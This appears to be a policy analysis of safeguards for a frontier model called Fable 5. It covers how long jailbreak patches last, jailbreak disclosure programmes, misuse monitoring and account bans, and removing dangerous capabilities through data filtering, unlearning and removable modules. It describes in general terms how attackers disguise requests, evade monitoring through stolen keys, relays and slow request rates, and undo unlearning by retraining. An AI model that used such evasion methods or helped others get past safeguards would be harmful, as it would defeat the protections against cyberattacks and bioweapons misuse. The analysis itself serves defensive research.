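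Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave are more optimistic. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to several developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they point to methods that let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

These views are compatible. A patch trained on questions about the butler will probably stop the same question about the widow, but it may not stop a reader who asks the chatbot to turn the novel into a school play. The few-examples result gives reason to expect a high p against attackers who vary a known trick, and Cui's objection gives reason to expect a lower p against those who invent a new kind of trick.

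Some gaps come from the filter's design, and training it on more examples may not close them. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers got forbidden information from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by disguising their requests. The filters were too weak to interpret the disguised text, so they passed it to models that could. Developers keep filters small because every request has to go through them. A patch for one disguise also leaves others available. The first of Fable 5's two classifiers may be harder to fool because it reads the model's internal signals, which may show that the model has interpreted a request a separate filter would miss.

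OpenAI's experience suggests that releasing a new model doesn't put an end to jailbreaks. After AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, testers found a universal jailbreak for the later GPT-5.6 Sol that got it to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

### The speed of repair

Anthropic says it will move quickly to keep its defences robust "to all known attacks" if a universal jailbreak becomes public. This is a promise to keep issuing patches, so how long each patch takes matters as much as how long it lasts.

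Suppose attackers need L days to find a new bypass after each patch, and the developer then needs m days to patch that one. For an attacker who uses every new bypass as soon as it exists,

p ≈ L / (L + m).

If L is 30 and m is 18, as it was in June, p is about 0.63. If the developer needs only one day, like the imaginary one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, p rises to 0.97. Fast repair can make up for a short-lived patch. If a patch lasts only five days, p is 0.83 when the next one takes a day, but 0.22 when it takes 18.

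Anthropic may be able to work faster than it did in June, when the new classifier had to satisfy government testers before the model could return. Working fast also requires enough staff, and in the month before the launch the company moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

Against ordinary criminals, a patch holds longer than the formula predicts, because most of them wouldn't hear of a new bypass on the day someone found it. It holds for less time than predicted against a team that keeps a second bypass in reserve and can switch to it the same afternoon.

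With those reservations, p is probably close to 0.99 for people who copy a published technique and give up when it fails. For criminals who wait for someone else to find and share the next technique, 0.6 to 0.9 seems reasonable over the first month, provided the developer keeps patching. A team as good as AISI's might find another way within days and tell nobody, so p could be below 0.3. These values are judgements, since nobody has measured p.

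Even the lowest of them is no worse than what a nationality rule seems to achieve. The rough figures for resale and false accounts suggested that such a rule would stop about 17.5% of misuse by determined criminals and almost none by a foreign intelligence service.

### Bypasses that nobody reports

A developer can't start repairing a bypass until it knows about it, so m includes the time the bypass stays secret. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a bypass and use it secretly for 60 more, and the developer then patches it in one day. In that case p is 0.33, whereas it would be 0.97 if the developer had learned of the bypass immediately. Halving the repair time would barely change p here, but an early report from an honest researcher would raise it greatly.

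After the June order, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms, which let researchers publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers straight away. The programme doesn't pay, although Anthropic has argued that a lack of well-paid ways to report jailbreaks is a risk, because someone who finds one may sell it instead.

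The rules are much stricter for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for such jailbreaks, but researchers must be accepted onto the programme and sign an agreement not to discuss their findings. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious flaw because the same jailbreak often works on similar models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's hacking programme is more open because of government pressure over Fable 5, not because hacking is less dangerous.

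Most other laboratories don't accept reports of jailbreaks through their security programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them, and their programmes, where they exist, deal with problems such as stolen data and broken logins. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

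Legal risk may partly explain this. When a developer acknowledges a report, it creates a record that victims could later use in court to show the developer was negligent. Researchers take a risk too, because testing for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use.

Secrecy is useful while a jailbreak still works. If a researcher publishes one that works on five companies' models and only one company has patched it, attackers can use it on the other four. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a patch or a set waiting period. Ordinary software security has long used waiting periods of a few months.

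They would eventually hand the job to an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988. The clearing house would warn every affected developer at once and publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes take. Those figures would replace the guesses for L and m. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

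### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Reporting a jailbreak to the developer also doesn't always produce a lasting fix. In July 2026 the researcher David Kuszmar described several jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) called for companies to slow deployment and be more open about such weaknesses. According to a Greek news report from December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), two of his seven techniques worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception. By his account, exactly the same prompts worked on Claude again, and Anthropic didn't answer his messages about it.

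The technique may be much older than his July article. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a technique with the same name that affected several AI services in April 2025. If the two are the same, the technique still worked more than 19 months after a public warning.

The December claim is weak evidence about the June patch. It rests on Kuszmar's word, as reported by a news site, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly. It also concerns Claude in general, with examples such as recipes for petrol bombs and illegal drugs, rather than the hacking classifiers on Fable 5. Still, the claim fits a known way for patches to fail.

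"Resolved" may have been true of the models on sale when Anthropic closed the report, but a fix made by training one model to refuse doesn't automatically carry over to the next, which learns its refusals afresh. A classifier that reads a model's internal signals (a probe) doesn't carry over automatically either, because those signals differ between models. For the public bounty on Opus 4.8, Anthropic reused Fable 5's training data but had to train a separate probe. The developer can carry forward the collection of examples. If it runs every reported jailbreak against each new model before release, it will find out within an afternoon whether an old one works again.

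## What monitoring catches, and how access rules help or hinder it

Even an unreported jailbreak leaves a record of requests and answers on the developer's servers. Searching this record is slower than blocking a request as it arrives, but the search can cover everything a user has done over days or weeks.

### From a record to a closed account

The developer first has to store the requests and answers. Automated systems then search them and flag individual exchanges that look dangerous, much as the real-time classifiers do.

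The next step is to link requests that look harmless on their own. Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot where the butler was on Tuesday night. That answer alone doesn't reveal the murderer. If the reader asks the same question about every other character, the answers together do reveal the murderer, but only someone who looks at all the questions together would notice. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a real example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work.

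Developers also link accounts that belong to the same operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Each account therefore held only a small part of the operation. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing can show that accounts belong together, as they did for Anthropic in DeepSeek's distillation campaign.

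Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. They close the accounts and use what they learned to improve the automated systems. Closing accounts one at a time does little to stop a network that replaces them, so Anthropic tries to trace the whole network to one organisation and ban all its accounts at once. OpenAI does much the same. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news article about an OpenAI post, reports that OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks.

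The last step is to warn other AI developers, because people who misuse one model often use several. OpenAI once told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after enforcement. Anthropic followed up and found a Claude account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50.

On Fable 5, monitoring matters most for requests that the classifiers let through on purpose. Anthropic's low-risk category, for example, includes listing a company's publicly reachable computers and researching the dark web. Anthropic allows many of these requests when they fall outside the safety margin, and it also intends to allow taking malware apart to see how it works. A thief choosing a target and a company checking its own exposure may send the same request, so monitoring can distinguish them only by what they ask before and after it.

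### Thirty days of records

Before Fable 5, some business customers used Claude under "zero data retention", so Anthropic stored none of their requests or Claude's answers. The 30-day rule ended this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Ordinary consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. A small group of reviewers can open it in some cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes most of the data after 30 days. It can keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*.

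Even a limited record slows a patient attacker. Suppose an attack takes 300 requests, and the system keeps records for 30 days and flags a user after 100 related requests. An attacker who sends ten a day is flagged on day 10, with two-thirds of the attack left. One who sends three a day never has more than 90 on record and is never flagged, but needs 100 days to finish. A closed model's lead over downloadable ones lasts only about five months, so that delay uses up much of it.

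Anthropic said in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies often strictly limit who may see their data, and they may have to notify every client before another company can store that data.

Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after these complaints, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems still search the records in the customer's own cloud storage, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. More than 100 companies helped design it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

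Warning the customer about misuse should work well when someone has stolen the customer's access key, since the customer wants to know. It works less well when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the person responsible. The arrangement therefore relies on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers, which is a form of access restriction.

Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed this temporary option in November, including for Fable 5.2. The real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has no stored record that would let it link them over days or weeks. In June, it said such linking was necessary to catch the most serious misuse.

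Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much misuse the 30-day record has caught. The company's September threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and only one of its cases, an attempt at distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. The classifiers may have driven misusers to weaker models. Anthropic says this happened with staff at the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), who gave up on Fable and switched to models they thought had weaker safeguards. But the number of cases would also be low if Anthropic had missed some misuse of Fable.

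### Three cases

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. The attacker mixed malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners, so they seemed to come from legitimate customers. By the time Anthropic stopped the campaign, the attacker had targeted 42 organisations, broken into at least 14, and copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the activity or whether the attacker came back.

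The second case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed research to make a virus spread more easily. Investigators traced this one request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic closed the accounts that month, helped take down the relays behind them, and notified other AI companies and the authorities.

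The platform's operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's users reached Claude through partners that had zero data retention. The operator also changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, but the research it was worried about continued.

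OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, about twelve weeks before the announcement. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, although Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. It isn't clear whether the group has returned, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption.

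These reports count only the misuse that the companies caught, and Anthropic says it picks its most notable cases rather than typical ones. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. We can't tell what share of malicious hackers' accounts Anthropic caught, because we don't know how many there were. A rise in bans could also come from either better detection or more misuse.

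### What a ban can still prevent

A ban can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic reports that hackers suspected of ties to a group called ShinyHunters used one stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Closing their accounts the next morning would have been too late to prevent that. Members of the same group also used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If they attacked one organisation a day for 21 days, a ban after the first day would have spared 20, and a ban after two weeks only seven.

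Some harm also continues after a user is banned. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that can monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped further development with Claude, but the finished system runs on the service's own computers.

The other limit is how soon the user returns. Let t be the number of days a developer needs to detect and ban a user, and k the number of days before that user has a working account again. If the user does equal harm on every active day and always comes back, monitoring stops a share

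k / (t + k).

The table uses invented numbers to show how access rules could change the result.

| How the user reaches the model | t (days) | k (days) | Share of harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account that is easy to replace | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| An account with a verified identity | 5 | 30 | 86% |
| A relay that hides who is asking | 15 | 1 | 6% |

The formula is too pessimistic if investigators recognise a returning user faster the second time. It doesn't apply to an attack that takes three hours, where the safeguards have to work immediately.

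### How access rules change what a developer can see

Verified identity should raise k, because a banned user needs another person's documents and not just another email address. The biology platform shows that a ban does little without verified identity. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a larger distillation campaign, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

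A developer can also wait until monitoring finds something suspicious before asking for documents, so that most honest users never face a check. Anthropic says it can demand an identity check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In both examples the developer uses what monitoring finds to decide where an access rule is needed.

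A restriction can also make monitoring harder by sending people to relays. Anthropic found one relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of these customers had the model draft a full grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. When a dozen people share an account, an apparent pattern in its traffic may not come from any one of them, and one person's actual pattern is harder to pick out. Banning the account also cuts off all of them, including those who did nothing dangerous, and the person of most concern may already have finished.

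A broad restriction makes this worse than a narrow one does. If a nationality rule drives thousands of honest foreigners to relays, the few attackers among them have more traffic to hide in. Location rules give people a similar reason to disguise themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the banned users had hidden behind virtual private networks.

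But getting around a restriction also leaves traces. The pox virus relay used some of the same network connections as accounts Anthropic had already banned. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the biology classifier let most of the work through because it could equally have led to medicines. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. Without the location rule, it would have had to decide whether the research itself was dangerous. Operators working for Iranian state bodies registered with foreign phone numbers, but gave themselves away by repeatedly naming their locations and employers in conversations with the model.

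The earlier figures for determined criminals show how much could depend on which effect is larger. With c at 0.7 and r at 0.25, a restriction keeps out 17.5% of the misuse, 52.5% returns through relays, and 30% comes from people the restriction never covered. The next table combines these shares with the invented values of t and k.

| Situation | Kept out by the restriction | Stopped by monitoring | Total |
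|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Restriction, and relays hide their users | 17.5% | 11.9% | 29.4% |
| Restriction, and relays make no difference to monitoring | 17.5% | 23.6% | 41.1% |
| Restriction, relays hide their users, and the developer verifies everyone else | 17.5% | 29.0% | 46.5% |

In the second row, weaker monitoring cancels nearly all the benefit of the restriction. In the last row, identity checks on the remaining users more than make up for the loss. A nationality rule that a company could enforce would need such checks, so it might work better than one would expect from its leaks. But most of the extra benefit would come from verifying identity, which a developer can do without excluding foreigners.

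Nobody appears to have measured how much access rules help or hinder monitoring. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, backed by data retention. The cases support this, since its classifiers couldn't identify a researcher's purpose from the request alone. But Anthropic gives no figures on whether it catches verified users sooner than anonymous ones or keeps them out for longer.

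A developer could hire testers to imitate the same slow misuse campaign through verified accounts, ordinary accounts and relays, using requests that look suspicious but are harmless. The investigators wouldn't know which accounts belonged to the testers. The developer would measure the time until each ban (t) and the time each tester then needed to get back in (k). Counting the campaigns that nobody noticed would also give a first estimate of how much real misuse is missing from the threat reports.

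## Can the dangerous capability be taken out of the model?

Access rules, patches and monitoring all try to stop people from using an ability that the model still has. If the model couldn't do the harmful task at all, a jailbreak couldn't make it do so. The developer would then have no reason to exclude anybody, so resellers and stolen keys would matter much less.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hacker News (2026) described them as one model shipped as two products, "split not by capability but by a layer of safety classifiers".

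### Where a developer can act

The library could keep its chatbot from revealing how novels end by leaving the last chapter of every novel out of the training data (data filtering). It could also train on the last chapters but confine what the model learns from them to one small part of the network, then delete that part. If the chatbot has already learned the endings, the library can train it again to suppress them (unlearning). Or it could pass every question about an ending to an older chatbot trained on fewer novels.

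| Method | When the developer acts | What happens to the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | The model never learns it, or learns it badly |
| Confining it to removable parts | During training | The developer can switch it off |
| Unlearning | After training | Further training suppresses it |
| Sending requests to a weaker model | When a request arrives | The stronger model keeps it |

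Anthropic uses the last method when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. This changes the service but doesn't remove the dangerous capability from the model, so a jailbreak that the classifiers miss still reaches the stronger model.

### Training a model without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would stay ignorant of biological threats if its training data left out text about them. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a classifier during the final phase to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation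 as training.

The researchers then asked the models about virology and laboratory methods, as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in performance on unrelated subjects.

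A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a useful article because of one bad paragraph or keep the bad paragraph with the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead. The models were too small to do anything dangerous, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on medical exams. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". An unfiltered model needed about a seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about a thirtieth to match a document-filtered one.

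Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for large models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has around three trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models.

A filtered model could create a new problem by giving confident nonsense. Rathi and Radford found that they could still train their filtered models to refuse medical questions. After that training, the best filtered model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. Models filtered by document did worse and also often refused harmless questions.

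### Prompting and retraining

Users of a hosted model like Fable 5 can send it prompts but can't change its weights, whereas people who download an open-weight model can train it further. A method for removing a dangerous capability may withstand prompting but fail after a few minutes of retraining.

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. The two did about equally well against attacks that used only prompts, with each ahead on some tests. But circuit breaking failed rapidly when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained nothing about biological threats. That training did not affect the filtered models, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the kind of material that the filter had removed.

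Work on unlearning since then has found a similar weakness. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood deliberate retraining, and nearly all of the biology score returned within 200 steps. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) retrained an unlearned model on 100 examples and recovered most of the lost score in 25 steps. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not stop it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia and measured how long each method's effect lasted.

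The effects of filtering training data last longer, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that they can still be undone with few resources. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn patterns in protein sequences.

| How the researchers removed the ability | Model | Result of retraining |
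|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (*Where, What, and How to Forget*) | 8 billion parameters | Score rose from 38.9% to 61.0% in 25 steps; it was 64.8% before unlearning |
| Unlearning (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Full recovery in 50 steps |
| Strict filtering (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Full recovery in 350 steps |
| Filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
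| Filtering (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion, proteins only | Full recovery for under $80 |

One step in the Wikipedia experiment used about eight times as much of the removed material as one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. Cost is a better measure than the number of steps, and it makes filtering look weaker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that renting the chips for the 10,000 steps would cost about $50.

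*Deep Ignorance* anticipates this and argues that the harder part is getting the right text to train on. The group that built the biology test and the documents behind it, along with similar sets for other subjects, reported spending over $200,000 on them. A real collection of weapons knowledge might be even harder to assemble. But the difficulty depends on the subject. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so anyone can download them even if a filter removed them from the model's training data.

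For Fable 5, most of this matters only if someone steals the weights, because ordinary users can't retrain the model. A method that is useless for an open-weight model could therefore still be worth using on a hosted one. Some developers, however, let customers train their own versions of a hosted model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that such a developer could reapply the unlearning with little compute after each customer's training, since the weights never leave its servers.

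A prompt can also supply knowledge the model lacks. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions, each given to the models with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking made them bad at using the abstracts, but none of the defences tested held up when the models were both retrained and given the text.

An attacker who already has the right document gains less from a model that can read it. The researchers also see a use for this ability in hosted models. A developer could keep the dangerous documents in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The public version would then have no such knowledge for a jailbreak to reveal.

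### Parts that the developer can switch off

A jailbreak of the public model gives unvetted users the abilities that verified access reserves for vetted ones. Filtering could fix this if the developer trained one model for the public and another for vetted users, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. Two recent methods are meant to produce both versions from one training run.

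Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads (units that relate the words in a text to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer of their Wikipedia model. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only those units could change. After training, the researchers set those units to zero. The model was then as hard to retrain as one trained on strictly filtered data, and it kept more knowledge of related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. Training took 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general quality.

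The method is also less sensitive than filtering to labelling mistakes, which are common. When the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were actually targets. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. With this method, once the reserved units have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology articles mostly change those units too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from those articles.

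Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can turn on any combination, so a hospital's security team might get cybersecurity without virology. Supporting the five versions they tested took a fifth as much computation as training five filtered models. Removal worked better in larger models, over a range of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

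In some of these results, however, the capability was only partly removed. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the model without a module still predicted text on that module's subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Filtering was less effective, producing a model that matched an ordinary one 85% of the way through training.

The cybersecurity module also learned from academic papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted similar text. They didn't test whether turning the module off would stop a model from writing an exploit. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, the two may be impossible to separate by any method.

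### Finding, fixing and exploiting flaws

Hacking is probably the worst case of this overlap. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. In one test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Two earlier Claude models each caused one crash at the third of five severity levels and none above it. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs.

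If nobody taught the skill directly, there may be no set of documents that could be filtered out to remove it. A model also needs to remember less to find flaws in code than to answer questions about biological viruses, because it usually has the code to read. The *Deep Ignorance* models did well when given the relevant text, and a user who wants to attack a program can normally supply the program.

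The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Exploit writing looks more like a narrow behaviour within programming.

Still, the abilities to find flaws and to exploit them can improve at different rates. On a similar test, Claude Opus 5 found something in 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic figures relayed by the security company MindFort. But SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working exploits. A defender could therefore have a model that is excellent at finding flaws but much less useful to an attacker.

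This doesn't show that Anthropic could take exploit writing out of Mythos 5 and leave the rest. Exploits may be harder, so that a model has to be better at everything before it can write them. Opus 5's progress supports this explanation, because Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically for hacking tasks and that any such skill probably reflects general gains. If so, the next general model may close the gap in exploit writing without anyone intending it.

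Some developers have tried to limit hacking ability during training. ITPro reports that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar at hacking, as would be expected if the effort had partly worked. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, yet AISI found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Neither model has been publicly compared with a version of itself trained normally, so it is hard to say how much difference these efforts made.

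*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a cleaner separation. Its method greatly reduced a model's score on questions about attacking computers, with little effect on general computing questions or on a broad test of general knowledge. But these tests measured knowledge, and a model that can't name any known attack might still notice that a program copies more data than it has room for.

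A developer can probably remove facts about hacking from a model, and might be able to reduce its ability to write the hardest kinds of exploits. The behaviour in the June report, repairing code and helping to test the repairs, is a much less promising target for removal. On that narrow point, the evidence so far supports the argument Moussouris made for Luta Security, that removal would make the model less useful for defence.

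### Does biology separate more cleanly?

It seems possible to remove a capability without much damage to the model's other abilities, at least when the capability is a whole subject. Rathi and Radford removed most of their models' medical ability with a small loss in biology and no visible loss in other sciences. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which normally get better at predicting the effects of mutations as they get larger, without viral proteins. The larger models then gained only 36% of the usual improvement on viruses but 99% of it on everything else. Removing some virus families had little effect on the others, so a model doesn't easily work out one family from the rest. Facts about a particular virus seem to depend on particular training data, unlike skill with code.

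The loss varied a lot between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models had done best. Prediction of mutation effects hardly changed for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried about pandemic flu would have gained almost nothing on that test from removing the data, despite the good average result.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge within a single subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) says that dangerous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and explanations of cause and effect. For example, a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more infectious both need to know how the virus enters a cell. Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine, which no developer would want to do to a public model, and their filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.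 *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping the knowledge and marking dangerous sentences during training, so that the model learns to refuse more selectively. That may suit honest biologists better, but a jailbreak could still expose the dangerous knowledge because it remains in the model.

Filtering training data is less effective against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge.

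### A remedy for the next model

A developer that learns of a jailbreak after training a model can't fix that model by filtering its training data. It has to decide which ability to remove, label the data, train a new model, repeat the safety training and test the result. Choosing the documents is relatively quick (the *Deep Ignorance* filter took about a day and a half on 80 chips), but the developer may not find out that the filter is wrong until after the next training run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as expensive, prone to error and slow to give feedback.

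Suppose the new model takes four months. In the earlier example of a universal jailbreak, open-weight models catch up after five months, and most of the preventable harm comes before then. Even if the new model completely lacked the dangerous capability, it would prevent only about 31% of the first-year harm that an immediate remedy could have prevented. The developer would still need a patch or a restriction in the meantime.

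Unlearning is faster because it starts from the finished model. It might work as an emergency measure on a hosted model, where attackers can't retrain the weights. But a developer in a hurry might trust a good test result too easily. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that the usual tests check whether a model's answers have changed, while attacks show that the knowledge is still in the weights. Before relying on unlearning, the developer would need skilled testers to attack the altered model with new prompts and to check that it can still do the ordinary tasks closest to the capability the developer tried to remove.

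Removing the capability from Fable 5 in June 2026 would also have achieved very little, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration in the Amazon report. Attackers would have used another model, and Fable 5 would have become worse at repairing code.

The choice is much easier before training starts, when the developer can filter out material that few customers need or put it in a module for vetted users. Several companies said in 2025 that they filter their training data for harmful content, but *Deep Ignorance* notes that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results. Anthropic staff helped write both studies of removable parts and the one on filtering tokens, but the company doesn't appear to have said whether it has used removable parts in a released model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still share one underlying model.

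Jailbreak reports can help a developer choose what to leave out of training. If testers keep getting a public model to reveal dangerous information that hardly any honest user asks for, the developer can patch the model now and leave that material out of the next training run.
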